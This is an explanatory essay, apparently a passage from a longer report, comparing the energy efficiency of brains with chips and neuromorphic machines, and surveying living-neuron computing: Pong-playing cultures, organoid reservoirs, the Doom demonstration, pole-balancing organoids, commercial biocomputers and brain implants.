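Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to reappear elsewhere as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum heat as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

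| Event | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature, at least | 3 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| Sending one bit through a chemical synapse | 4 × 10^−16 | 140,000 |
| One 16-bit operation on a chip | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
| One synaptic event, as a share of the brain's 20 watts | 2 × 10^−13 | 70 million |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
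| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

The second row is Karbowski's figure, and the chip and memory figures come from Ho and colleagues. The fourth row is the brain's total power divided by 10^14 synaptic events per second, so it includes the energy for firing spikes and keeping the cells alive. Even so, the brain uses about as much energy per synaptic event as a chip uses for one 16-bit operation. Computers use more energy to simulate the event because that takes memory reads and many other operations besides the addition.

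Ordinary chips cannot get close to Landauer's limit, because at such low energies heat would flip bits at random. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times that energy for a reliable transistor, assume that at least 30 transistors switch for each 4-bit operation, and add the energy needed to charge the wires. They estimate a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than 2023 chips. Graphics chips have been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

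A chip at this ceiling could use about 21 watts to perform the 10^17 operations per second needed to simulate every neuron in a human brain with the Hodgkin-Huxley model. But these would be 4-bit operations, and four bits can represent only 16 values, far too few for a neuron's voltage.

### How close is the brain to its limits?

Estimates of the brain's efficiency range from less than a hundred-thousandth of what Landauer's limit allows to 79 per cent of it. The low estimate, Karbowski's, is for sending a bit through a synapse. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (Ma and Guo, 2026) gives the high estimate, modelling the brain as spheres of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of voltage. It estimates that such a brain could perform at most 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would have to give off at least 2.37 watts, which is 79 per cent of the 3 watts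 or so that an earlier study estimated the brain uses for computing and communication.

At Landauer's limit, however, 2.37 watts is enough to erase 8 × 10^20 bits per second. That is 128 bits per operation, the size of two double-precision numbers. It is also nearly two million bits per second for each synapse in Ma and Guo's model, though a typical synapse receives only about one spike per second. The 79 per cent figure therefore seems to depend on assuming that the brain calculates in double precision. Ma and Guo call their minimum "merely a rough reference".

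The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). Riedel pointed out that living things sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate roughly five bits.

The brain might still be close to the practical limit for a machine of its kind, as Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*. Cannell assumes that for every nanometre a signal travels, it loses about as much energy as it takes to hold a bit reliably, which is up to about 50 times Landauer's limit. For all the brain's wiring, this comes to about 1 watt. Cannell also treats a synapse as multiplying numbers with about 8 bits of precision. This takes roughly 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, random variation would blur the result. All the synapses together would need another 0.1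 to 1 watt. Cannell takes the brain's actual power to be about 10 watts, which is within about a factor of ten of this minimum.

The blogger DaemonicSigil disputed each step in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Physics requires a machine to lose only Landauer's minimum when it erases a bit, however much energy holds the bit in place, and a better machine could recover the rest. By this standard, a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers with about one 20,000th of the energy that Cannell allows. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that the claim was only about conventional computers, which discard the energy of each bit, and agreed that the wording should have made this clearer.

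Cannell's lower bound for energy loss in wires, about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, was also challenged. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces an entrant's calculation that a 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.05. Wires on real chips do lose 10 to 100, but the entrant attributed this to engineering constraints, not a law of physics. The contest's organiser was very sympathetic to Cannell's view at first but became much more sceptical.

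The brain is therefore far from the physical limits, but it may still be hard to beat with parts that discard the energy of every signal. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert presumed that evolution had heavily optimised the brain because the brain uses so much energy. Computers that recover the energy of their bits could in principle do much better, but Wolpert reported that physicists in the field regard one version, logically reversible computation, as a non-starter.

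### What happens when a spike arrives

A digital neuromorphic chip divides its memory among many small processors, called cores. Each core stores the voltages of its own neurons and usually the synapses that lead to them. A typical design handles a spike as follows:

1. The core that simulates the firing neuron sends out a short message with the neuron's number.
2. The chip's internal network carries the message to the cores that store that neuron's synapses.
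3. Each of these cores looks up the number in its own memory and finds the target neurons, strengths and delays.
4. It adds each strength to the target's input for the moment when the signal is due.

This is event-driven updating built into the hardware, so cores that receive no spikes do little work. Analogue chips such as BrainScaleS-2 don't even have to calculate a neuron's voltage, because the voltage in each neuron circuit rises and leaks away much as it does in a real neuron.

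Chips built to behave like neurons are less flexible than general-purpose ones. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) compare several chips in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, using a standard model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of its surface. The model has 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses. SpiNNaker, a machine developed in Manchester, was designed for steps of 1 ms, but the model uses steps of 0.1 ms. SpiNNaker first ran it 20 times slower than real time, and reached real time only after programmers had rearranged the work to suit this particular model. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth restrict the precision of synapses, the length of delays and the behaviour of neurons. BrainScaleS-2 has only 131,072 synapses per chip, so the model would need more than 2,000 chips.

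Schöfmann and colleagues use programmable chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own fast memory. The team arranged the 5,888 cores of four chips in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns. Each row combines its neurons' spikes into one list and sends it to one core in each column. That core stores only the synapses from that row, so it doesn't have to search through the whole network's spikes. Changing the neuron model takes seconds, because programmers only need to recompile some code.

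The model ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this network. The four chips drew about 290 watts, calculated from the total energy. With eight chips, the speed fell to 15.6 times real time at best, because the network is so small that keeping its data close together matters more than having extra cores.

| Hardware | Year | Speed relative to real time | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
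|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker 1 | 2019 | 1 | 601 |
| Server processors | 2022 | 1.9 | 480 |
| Graphics chip | 2023 | 3.7 | 74 |
| 35 boards of reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 | 48 |
| One reconfigurable chip | 2024 | 1.3 | 9 to 21 |
| Four Graphcore chips | 2026 | 22.7 | 13 |

The Graphcore chips use about 1/37 as much energy per event as the server processors, a large saving but far less than 10,000-fold. SpiNNaker 1, the only machine in the table built specifically for spiking neurons, used the most, though its chips were by far the oldest. The measurements are also not strictly comparable, because the figure for the 35 boards includes external memory and other parts, while the Graphcore figure covers only the chips.

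### Billions of neurons on a few kilowatts

The largest neuromorphic machines have room for more than a billion neurons. Intel announced Hala Point in 2024, and Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey in 2025. Their developers give these capacities:

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 | up to 2,600 watts |
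| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 20 watts |

About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain and would draw roughly 200 kilowatts. But reaching even 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of them and 2 megawatts.

SpiNNaker 2, the successor to the Manchester machine, is harder to compare because its neurons are software. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processors, and each processor can simulate roughly 1,000 simple neurons. The machine in Dresden, with about 35,000 chips, could simulate about 5 billion. More complex neurons or more synapses would reduce that number, and the machine's power use also depends on the program.

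A machine's power draw is hard to interpret unless you know what the machine is doing. IBM's older TrueNorth chip has a million neurons and draws 70 milliwatts. Per neuron, that is about a thirtieth of Hala Point's maximum power. But TrueNorth's figure is for a single chip running in real time, whereas Hala Point's is the maximum for a complete machine that can run much faster.

Peking University's 2026 chip doesn't belong in the table because the program it was tested on calculates the brain's shape, not its activity. *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (Peking University, 2026) gives no number of neurons or synapses. The claim that the chip is up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 graphics chip concerns cortical surface reconstruction, which produces a three-dimensional model of the brain's folds. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up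 to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports that the reconstruction takes less than half a second and could help surgeons find their way during operations.

The technical paper, *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), gives a range of 50 to 478 times, based on both hardware measurements and simulations. The "neural dynamical system" in its title is a set of equations that includes an artificial neural network.

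The chip's method of saving energy is still relevant to brain simulation. A memristor is a component whose electrical conductance stores a number. Applying a voltage to it produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply and add numbers where it stores them. Peking University reports that the chip uses 12 to 25 times less power than other specialised chips for such equations. Nobody has shown that it would save as much on a network of spiking neurons, where most of the work is delivering spikes to scattered targets.

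### Does thinking depend on cheap energy?

Philosophers call thinking "substrate-independent" if it does not require any particular material. In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that energy makes this implausible, and Chirimuuta's work builds on the argument. Thagard's version goes roughly like this:

1. Real information processing depends on energy.
2. How a system gets and uses energy depends on its material.
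3. So information processing depends on its material.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard admits that this is not a strict proof, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. By "A depends on B" he means that changes in B cause important changes in A. In this sense the premises are true, and so is the third step, since a brain and a computer use very different amounts of energy for the same work. But the fourth step does not follow. Substrate independence allows energy use to change with the material, as long as the thinking can stay the same. *Against functionalism* compares a steel wing and a bird's wing, which need very different amounts of energy but both produce lift.

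Thagard has a better argument about speed. An animal that takes too long to recognise a predator gets eaten, so a process that follows the right steps too slowly may fail to do its job. If a shortage of energy slowed down a robot's simulated brain, the robot might be unable to cope with its surroundings. But speed matters only in relation to those surroundings. A slow simulated brain could still recognise the predator in time if its world were simulated at the same slow speed, and a slow simulation could still prove a theorem.

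He also uses energy to argue against the thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace neurons with silicon chips. The chips would be too large, would need a different energy supply, and would be hard to coordinate with the remaining cells. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could perform the operation, but they do not show what the patient would think or feel if it succeeded.

Thagard claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, not in every possible one, and he does not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible. He also suspects that consciousness may depend on the particular kind of energy that brains use, but a computer's higher electricity use gives no reason to expect it to have less conscious experience.

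Chirimuuta's concept of practical medium independence avoids the gap in Thagard's argument because it concerns only what is feasible. A system is independent of its material in this practical sense if people could feasibly implement a formal description of it in a fundamentally different material, and if that description accounts for everything the system is known to do. The second condition makes the first harder to meet, because a more detailed description is harder to run.

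The power needed depends heavily on the level of detail. At 150 femtojoules per operation, simulating Hodgkin-Huxley neurons at 10^17 operations per second takes 15 kilowatts, not counting the energy to move data. Simulating the chemistry inside cells, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated at 10^25 operations per second, would take 1.5 terawatts, roughly two-fifths of the world's electricity. At Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling, it would take about 2 gigawatts, the output of a large power station, if 4-bit arithmetic were precise enough. Energy is therefore not a serious obstacle if thinking depends only on spikes and voltages, but if it depends on the chemistry inside every cell, simulating it would take too much power on today's chips, though it would remain possible in principle.

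## Living neurons joined to electronics

A laboratory can also use real neurons instead of simulating them. A neuron-hardware hybrid is a device in which living neurons and electronics exchange signals and perform a task together. The neurons may grow on a chip in a dish, or surgeons may implant a chip in a living brain. In both cases, the activity of the cells replaces calculations that a simulation would need, but an ordinary computer still does part of the work.

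Joining living neurons to electronics is a fairly old idea. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* (2008) describes an experiment in which the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, steered a small robot. When the researchers changed the sensitivity of the sensors on one side of the robot, the brainstem tended to compensate.

### From skin cells to a working culture

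Most experiments with human neurons on a chip follow similar steps. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe theirs in detail in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*.

1. Technicians turn skin cells from a donor into stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body.
2. They add chemicals that steer the stem cells towards becoming neurons of the cortex. This takes about a month.
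3. They place about a million of the young cells on an electrode array, under a warm nutrient liquid. The cells grow branches and form synapses, and after about 80 days they fire across the whole array.
4. A computer encodes an input, such as the position of a ball, as small voltage pulses at chosen electrodes.
5. Other electrodes detect the cells' spikes. Software counts the spikes and converts the counts into an action, such as moving a paddle.
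6. The computer works out what the action achieved and stimulates the cells accordingly. If this changes their synapses, the same input may lead to a different action next time.

Instead of flat layers of cells, some laboratories use organoids, which are small balls of tissue that grow from stem cells and resemble part of a developing brain. An electrode array under an organoid touches only one side of it, so most of its neurons are out of reach.

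### Pong

Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. In the 2022 experiment, Kagan and colleagues connected layers of 800,000 to a million mouse or human cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's location to the cells with electrical pulses. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode was used, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached.

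The array recorded from 1,024 electrodes. Every 10 ms, software compared the spikes in two groups of motor regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which group was more active. After a hit, all eight stimulating electrodes delivered the same pulses together, at 100 per second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. The ball then started again in a random direction.

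This feedback rule comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If that is right, the cells should come to avoid misses, because misses bring unpredictable signals. Kagan and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, in which the cells improve without predicting anything. The regular pulses might stabilise whichever connections had just produced a hit, and the random ones might disrupt those that had produced a miss.

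Each session lasted 20 minutes. The researchers compared the average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes with that in the last fifteen. They ran 101 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human ones. The controls were chips with liquid but no cells, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a simulated player driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received signals about the ball improved. The change was 6.15 times its standard error for mouse cells and 10.44 times for human cells. Dividing these figures by the square root of the number of sessions gives effect sizes of roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are fairly large.

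The result is weaker than one would expect from its tiny p values (about 4 × 10^−19 for the human cells), because sessions with the same culture are not independent and there were only eleven human cultures. The human cells also began worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start. By the end, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than every control group, but the human cells beat only the simulated player in the number of rallies with more than three hits. The cultures also did not reliably remember anything from one day to the next, and appeared to learn the game afresh each session.

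A further 486 sessions tested the feedback. Some cultures received the usual feedback, some had four seconds of silence after a miss, and some received signals about the ball but no feedback. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. This is the study's best evidence that the cells responded to the consequences of their actions and that stimulation alone did not improve their play.

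Software contributed little to the improvement. It scaled the activity of the motor regions so that a culture with lopsided activity would not always push the paddle the same way, but it did not learn how to interpret the spikes. In an earlier pilot, an algorithm had helped choose the layout of the motor regions, but the researchers then used the same layout for every culture.

Improving at Pong does not require neurons. Strong et al. (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, connected a water-filled plastic gel to a simulated game of Pong, and the gel's performance improved too. Electrical pulses move charged particles through the gel, and the particles drift back slowly, so its present state depends on past pulses. A better score is therefore poor evidence of anything resembling intelligence, although the gel result does not explain why Kagan's cultures needed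 feedback.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the cultures from these experiments with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns from rewards. The cultures did better when both had the same small amount of practice, but with enough practice, deep reinforcement learning programs play Pong far better than any culture has.

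### The argument over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues wrote that the cells displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior", defining sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the scientific community's negative reaction to the article was legitimate and questioned whether the experiment demonstrated what its title claimed.

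Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant to give the word "sentience" a more modest meaning, not to create a sensation. In the theory they were using, "surprise" and "belief" are also names for mathematical quantities. They agreed that the field needs standard definitions and proposed that papers include glossaries.

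The dispute is mostly about wording, which matters because many readers take "sentient" to mean "able to feel". Anil Seth avoids the word for this reason in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Kagan's definition is also so broad that the gel might satisfy it, depending on what counts as adaptive. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre that the cultures showed simple circuit responses, which were interesting but not science fiction's "intelligence in a dish". Learning is part of thinking in the functional sense, and the cultures learned a little, for a few minutes at a time. The experiment did not test whether they felt anything.

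### Brainoware and trained readouts

In 2023, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University presented Brainoware, which uses a human brain organoid for reservoir computing. In this method, an input disturbs a complicated system, called the reservoir, and a simple program learns to interpret the disturbance. According to *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* (2026), Brainoware's tasks included recognising speech and predicting the results of a nonlinear equation.

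Suppose two speakers pronounce the same vowel. The computer converts each recording into a different series of pulses, and the organoid responds to each series with a different pattern of spikes. The readout program gives each electrode a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted total separates the two speakers. This works without the organoid learning anything, as long as it responds differently to different sounds.

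Many physical systems can serve as a reservoir. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a tank of water, and a simple program learned to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one" by the ripples. High accuracy in a reservoir is therefore weak evidence of what neurons in particular contribute.

Guo's team trained Brainoware for two days, and its accuracy at speech recognition rose to about 78 per cent. Organoids given a drug that blocks changes in synapses did not improve. This comparison is better evidence than accuracy alone, and it suggests that changes in the tissue made the sounds easier to separate, though the program still had to attach the right names to them.

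*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) reports a similar division of labour. The researchers converted a touch sensor's signals into pulses, and software identified Braille letters from the organoids' responses. Those responses did not affect what the organoids received next, so the experiment tested how well they carried information, not whether they learned.

### Who was playing Doom?

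In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player moves through corridors and shoots enemies. The neurons played like a beginner, and their character died often. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that independent researcher Sean Cole combined the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and that the combination did better than the algorithm alone.

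Cole, in *doom-neuron*, documents the program. It works roughly like this:

1. An artificial neural network, the encoder, receives the game image and the distances to nearby walls. It decides which electrodes to stimulate, how often and how strongly.
2. The cells respond, and the chip counts their spikes.
3. A decoder multiplies the spike counts by a set of weights to choose an action.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to increase the score. The cells also receive stimulation that depends on how well the game is going.

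So learning could take place in the encoder, the cells or the decoder. Cole argues that the cells learn, because the player did not improve when the program replaced their spikes with zeros or random numbers. But this test cannot show that the cells learn, since all information about the game reaches the decoder through the spikes. If plain wires took the place of the neurons, the encoder could learn to send a pulse down the first wire whenever the player should turn left, and the decoder could learn to turn left whenever that wire was active. Replacing the wires' signals with zeros or noise would still stop the player from improving, even though the wires had learned nothing.

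Cole reports a more useful test, in which the score still rose with the encoder's weights frozen. The improvement could have come from the cells or from the decoder, whose weights can change under the program's default settings. Freezing both the encoder and the decoder would isolate the cells' contribution. Another good control would be to block changes in the cells' synapses with a drug, as Guo's team did. Cole gives no scores for any of these tests, and the results table in the project's Mintlify documentation lists expected outcomes, not measured ones.

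Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, suspects that the ordinary software may be learning to bypass the neurons, and quotes Cole's remark that the decoder tends to take over the choice of actions. In Cole's documentation, that remark is about a more powerful optional decoder, not the simple one in the video, and may come from tests with random spikes instead of real ones. Buntz's broader doubt is still justified, because nobody has shown that the neurons supply the strategy rather than just passing on the encoder's.

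### Balancing a pole

The best-controlled result since the Pong experiment comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues had mouse organoids balance a virtual pole hinged to a cart, a task much like balancing a ruler on one's palm. The pole falls within seconds unless the controller keeps correcting it.

The team first stimulated neurons one at a time to find out which others they made fire. They then chose two to receive the angle of the pole and two whose firing rates set the push on the cart. They used another five to twelve for training. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. If the last five attempts were worse on average than the last twenty, the computer sent a short burst of pulses to some of the training neurons. It never did so while the organoid was balancing the pole.

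The researchers compared three training methods, using 15-minute cycles separated by 45 minutes of rest. They called a cycle proficient if its better attempts lasted at least 20.5 seconds, a level that the best random computer controller reached only about 1 per cent of the time.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Pulses to randomly chosen neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
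| Pulses to neurons chosen by an algorithm | 92 | 22.8% |
| Chosen by an algorithm, in every cycle of the experiment | 141 | 45.4% |

The first three rows come from experiments that alternated between methods, so the fair comparison is 22.8 per cent against 4.4. *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the published study, compares 46 per cent with 4.5. The higher figure matches the experiments that used the algorithm in every cycle, and using it makes the advantage look about twice as large.

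It is clearer here than in Doom how much of the learning happened in the tissue and how much in the software. The software did not learn how to encode the angle or decode the push, so changes in the organoid must account for most of the better balancing within a cycle. But an algorithm learned which pairs of neurons were worth stimulating, and it updated its estimates throughout the experiment. The organoid's improvement lasted only minutes and vanished during the 45-minute rest, so the only lasting learning was the algorithm's, about how to train that organoid. The experimenters also chose the neurons, and switched to others if the organoid never kept the pole up for 10 seconds in the first cycle.

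David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, expects long-term learning to need organoids with several brain regions. He says the aim is to study the brain and its diseases, not to replace robot controllers with tissue.

### What is for sale

Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a box that holds human neurons on a chip along with the pumps and temperature control that keep them alive. Customers can also run programs on the company's own units over the internet. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out human brain organoids in a similar way. Its Neuroplatform gives researchers around-the-clock access to 16 of them, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* (2025). FinalSpark can also deliver chemicals to the organoids, so researchers can use dopamine as a reward.

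| System | Living cells | Electrodes | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong cultures, 2022 | 800,000 to 1 million | 8 stimulating, 1,024 recording | over 3 months |
| CL1 | 200,000 to 800,000 | 59 | up to 6 months |
| One FinalSpark organoid | about 10,000 | 8 | about 100 days |

Reports differ on how many neurons a CL1 contains. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives 200,000 per unit. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for a rack of 20 units, or 800,000 each. The likeliest explanation comes from Scientific American, which reports that a unit can house about 800,000 neurons but that the Doom demonstration used only 200,000. The rack could still contain anywhere from 4 million to 16 million neurons.

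The rack began operating in August 2026 at the medical school of the National University of Singapore. Cortical Labs supplied the units, the data-centre developer DayOne provided money and the facility, and the medical school grows the cells. Nexithon Technologies reports that Cortical Labs already runs 120 units in Melbourne. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's figure of about 25 watts per unit, or 500 watts for 20. The company puts a whole rack at 800 to 1,000 watts, which presumably covers more units or some shared equipment. Most of this power must go to the electronics and life support, because 800,000 neurons would need only about 0.2 milliwatts at the human brain's power use per neuron.

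When a culture dies, whatever it learned is lost, and nobody can copy its synapses to a new culture. This hardly matters now, because neither the Pong cultures nor the pole-balancing organoids kept their skills for even a day, but it would matter a great deal if someone trained a culture for months.

### Reading from a living brain

An implant connects to neurons that already work together, so nobody has to train them from scratch. It can record their activity, stimulate them, or both. Software decodes the recordings to infer what the person is trying to say or do.

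In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a speech implant in a man who had largely lost the ability to speak because of motor neurone disease. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls the mouth and tongue.

1. The man tries to say a sentence, and neurons near the electrodes fire.
2. Software measures the activity at each electrode every 20 ms.
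3. An artificial neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting.
4. A language model finds a likely sentence that fits the sounds, and a computer reads it aloud.

The last step, a language model, can correct many mistakes. If the network scores "I want some water" and "I want some waiter" about equally, the language model will choose the first. So part of the accuracy comes from the model's knowledge of English rather than the electrode recordings. The model also makes unusual sentences harder to say, because it gives common ones higher scores. But the intention still comes from the brain, and the program can't complete a sentence without it.

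In 2025 the same group reported that the man had used the system at home for nearly two years, at about 56 words per minute, and that it got up to 99 per cent of words right in tests. Ordinary conversation is around 150 words per minute. The system has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so each word conveys at most 17 bits, and 56 words per minute is at most 16 bits per second. Other systems have been faster but less accurate. In 2023 Sean Metzger, Edward Chang and colleagues reached 78 words per minute with 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain, but got about a quarter of the words wrong.

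Electrode counts are rising faster than communication speeds. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. In 2024 its first user controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second. In December 2025 a team led from Columbia University described a chip as thin as a hair that rests on the surface of the brain and has 65,536 electrodes. It can record from 1,024 of them at once and send about 100 million bits per second by radio. So far the team has reported long-term tests in animals. The radio link carries millions of times more than the 16 bits per second that a user conveys through speech, because most of that data is raw voltage readings, from which software extracts a few intentions.

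### Writing to a living brain

Stimulation works in the other direction. A pulse of current makes nearby neurons fire, and the person may feel a touch or see a spot of light. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues tested this with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When sensors in the robot's hand triggered stimulation of the part of his brain that handles touch, he picked up and moved an object in about 10 seconds, compared with about 21 without stimulation.

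Memory prostheses combine recording and stimulation. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. They built a mathematical model of how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next when the person remembered a picture correctly. In later trials, they stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted. Performance on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent over each person's own baseline.

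In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues tested a simpler version that used one fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or buildings. It made a noticeable difference in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse. Michael Kahana's group instead stimulated the side of the brain only when a program predicted that the person was about to fail to store a word. In 2023 the group reported that this improved recall by 19 per cent in eight people with brain injuries.

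These trials were small. The devices helped the hippocampus store something the person was seeing or reading at the time, but they did not hold memories. To build a chip that stored a memory and later returned it, engineers would need to know which synapses the memory had changed, and no electrode array can measure that.

### Why a few thousand contacts are not enough

An implant with 1,024 recording channels has one channel for every 84 million neurons in the brain. If the Columbia chip could use all its electrodes at once, it would still have only one for every 1.3 million neurons. Each electrode can pick out spikes only from cells within about a tenth of a millimetre, and usually from a handful of them at most.

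Speech decoding works despite this because many neurons take part in the same tongue movement. Recording a few hundred of them gives a fair picture of the whole group, as a poll of a thousand people can predict an election. But the recording doesn't show what each of the other neurons is doing, so an implant that can tell which word someone is trying to say cannot recover the particular connections that make up that person's memories.

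Stimulation is even cruder, because the current from one contact spreads through the tissue and also excites fibres passing through it. Neurons that would normally fire at different times may then fire together. The electronics can therefore influence a group of cells, but cannot reproduce the separate signals each cell normally receives.

Adding contacts is difficult because each one takes up space and uses power. Inserting electrodes damages blood vessels, scar tissue can gradually weaken the signals, and a chip that warms the brain by more than a degree or so may harm it. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. Going from 1,000 neurons to the brain's 86 billion would take about 26 doublings, or nearly two centuries at that rate. New methods may well be faster, but no existing implant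 comes close to the surgery in Chalmers's thought experiment, which replaces every neuron with a chip.

Neurons in a dish have a milder version of the same problem. A CL1 with 59 electrodes and 200,000 neurons has one electrode for about every 3,400 neurons. Most of the neurons can take part in a computation only through their connections to the few that the electrodes can reach.

### Implants that carry living neurons

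An implant could get around the shortage of contacts by using neurons as part of its wiring. A metal electrode affects whatever lies near it, but a transplanted neuron can grow into the brain and form thousands of synapses with particular cells.

Dayo Adewole, Kacy Cullen and colleagues built such "living electrodes" in 2021. They grew neurons inside thin tubes of gel, with long fibres running down the middle, and implanted the tubes in rats. The neurons at the outer end respond to light, so a device on the surface can activate them without entering the brain. Their fibres then carry the signal inwards. The implanted neurons survived, and some appeared to form synapses with the rats' own cells.

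In 2022 Omer Revah, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues showed that transplanted human neurons can affect an animal's behavior. They put human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, where the tissue grew and joined the rats' circuits. The researchers then used light to activate the human neurons whenever water was available, and the rats learned to treat the activation as a signal to lick. The same year, Madison Wilson and colleagues implanted human organoids in the brains of mice, placed a transparent electrode array over them, and recorded the organoids' responses when the mice saw light.

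In 2024, the company Science Corporation described a device that combines the two parts. A chip on the surface of a mouse's brain holds light-sensitive neurons in tiny wells, and their fibres grow into the tissue below. Some of the mice learned to respond when the device switched the neurons on. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* (2026) proposes similar devices for people with brain damage. Electronics would monitor the graft and the surrounding brain, and stimulate the graft while the patient practised a movement, to strengthen useful connections.

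No one has reported testing such a device in a person, but surgeons have transplanted neurons without electronics. In two small trials reported in 2025, dopamine-producing cells grown from stem cells survived for at least 18 months in the brains of people with Parkinson's disease and formed no tumours. Recipients of donor cells needed drugs to prevent rejection, at least at first.

If a million transplanted neurons each formed 1,000 synapses, the graft would have a billion connections to the brain, about one for every 100,000 synapses already there. That is many more than metal contacts can provide, but the electronics would not have a billion separate channels. The chip would still have to control each of the million transplanted neurons individually, and it could not determine which brain cells they connected to.

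## Which is cheaper: simulating neurons or using living ones?

A neuron in a living brain runs on about a quarter of a billionth of a watt, and simulating one in detail takes far more power. Some companies and researchers conclude that if simulating a neuron faithfully costs much more than keeping one alive, anyone who needs what neurons do should attach electronics to real ones.

The argument for using living neurons can fail in two ways. The equipment that keeps the neurons alive and communicates with them may cost more than the neurons save. Or a program that doesn't resemble a brain may do the same job for less.

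### Who makes the argument

Fred Jordan, a founder of FinalSpark, and Martin Kutter first tried to build a thinking machine from artificial neural networks, which have since become the basis of language models. They made less progress than they had hoped and used a lot of electricity. "Maybe it's a better idea to use real neurons," Jordan says in Spichak's *Biocomputing* (2026). The company's goal is AI that uses 100,000 times less energy, according to Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*.

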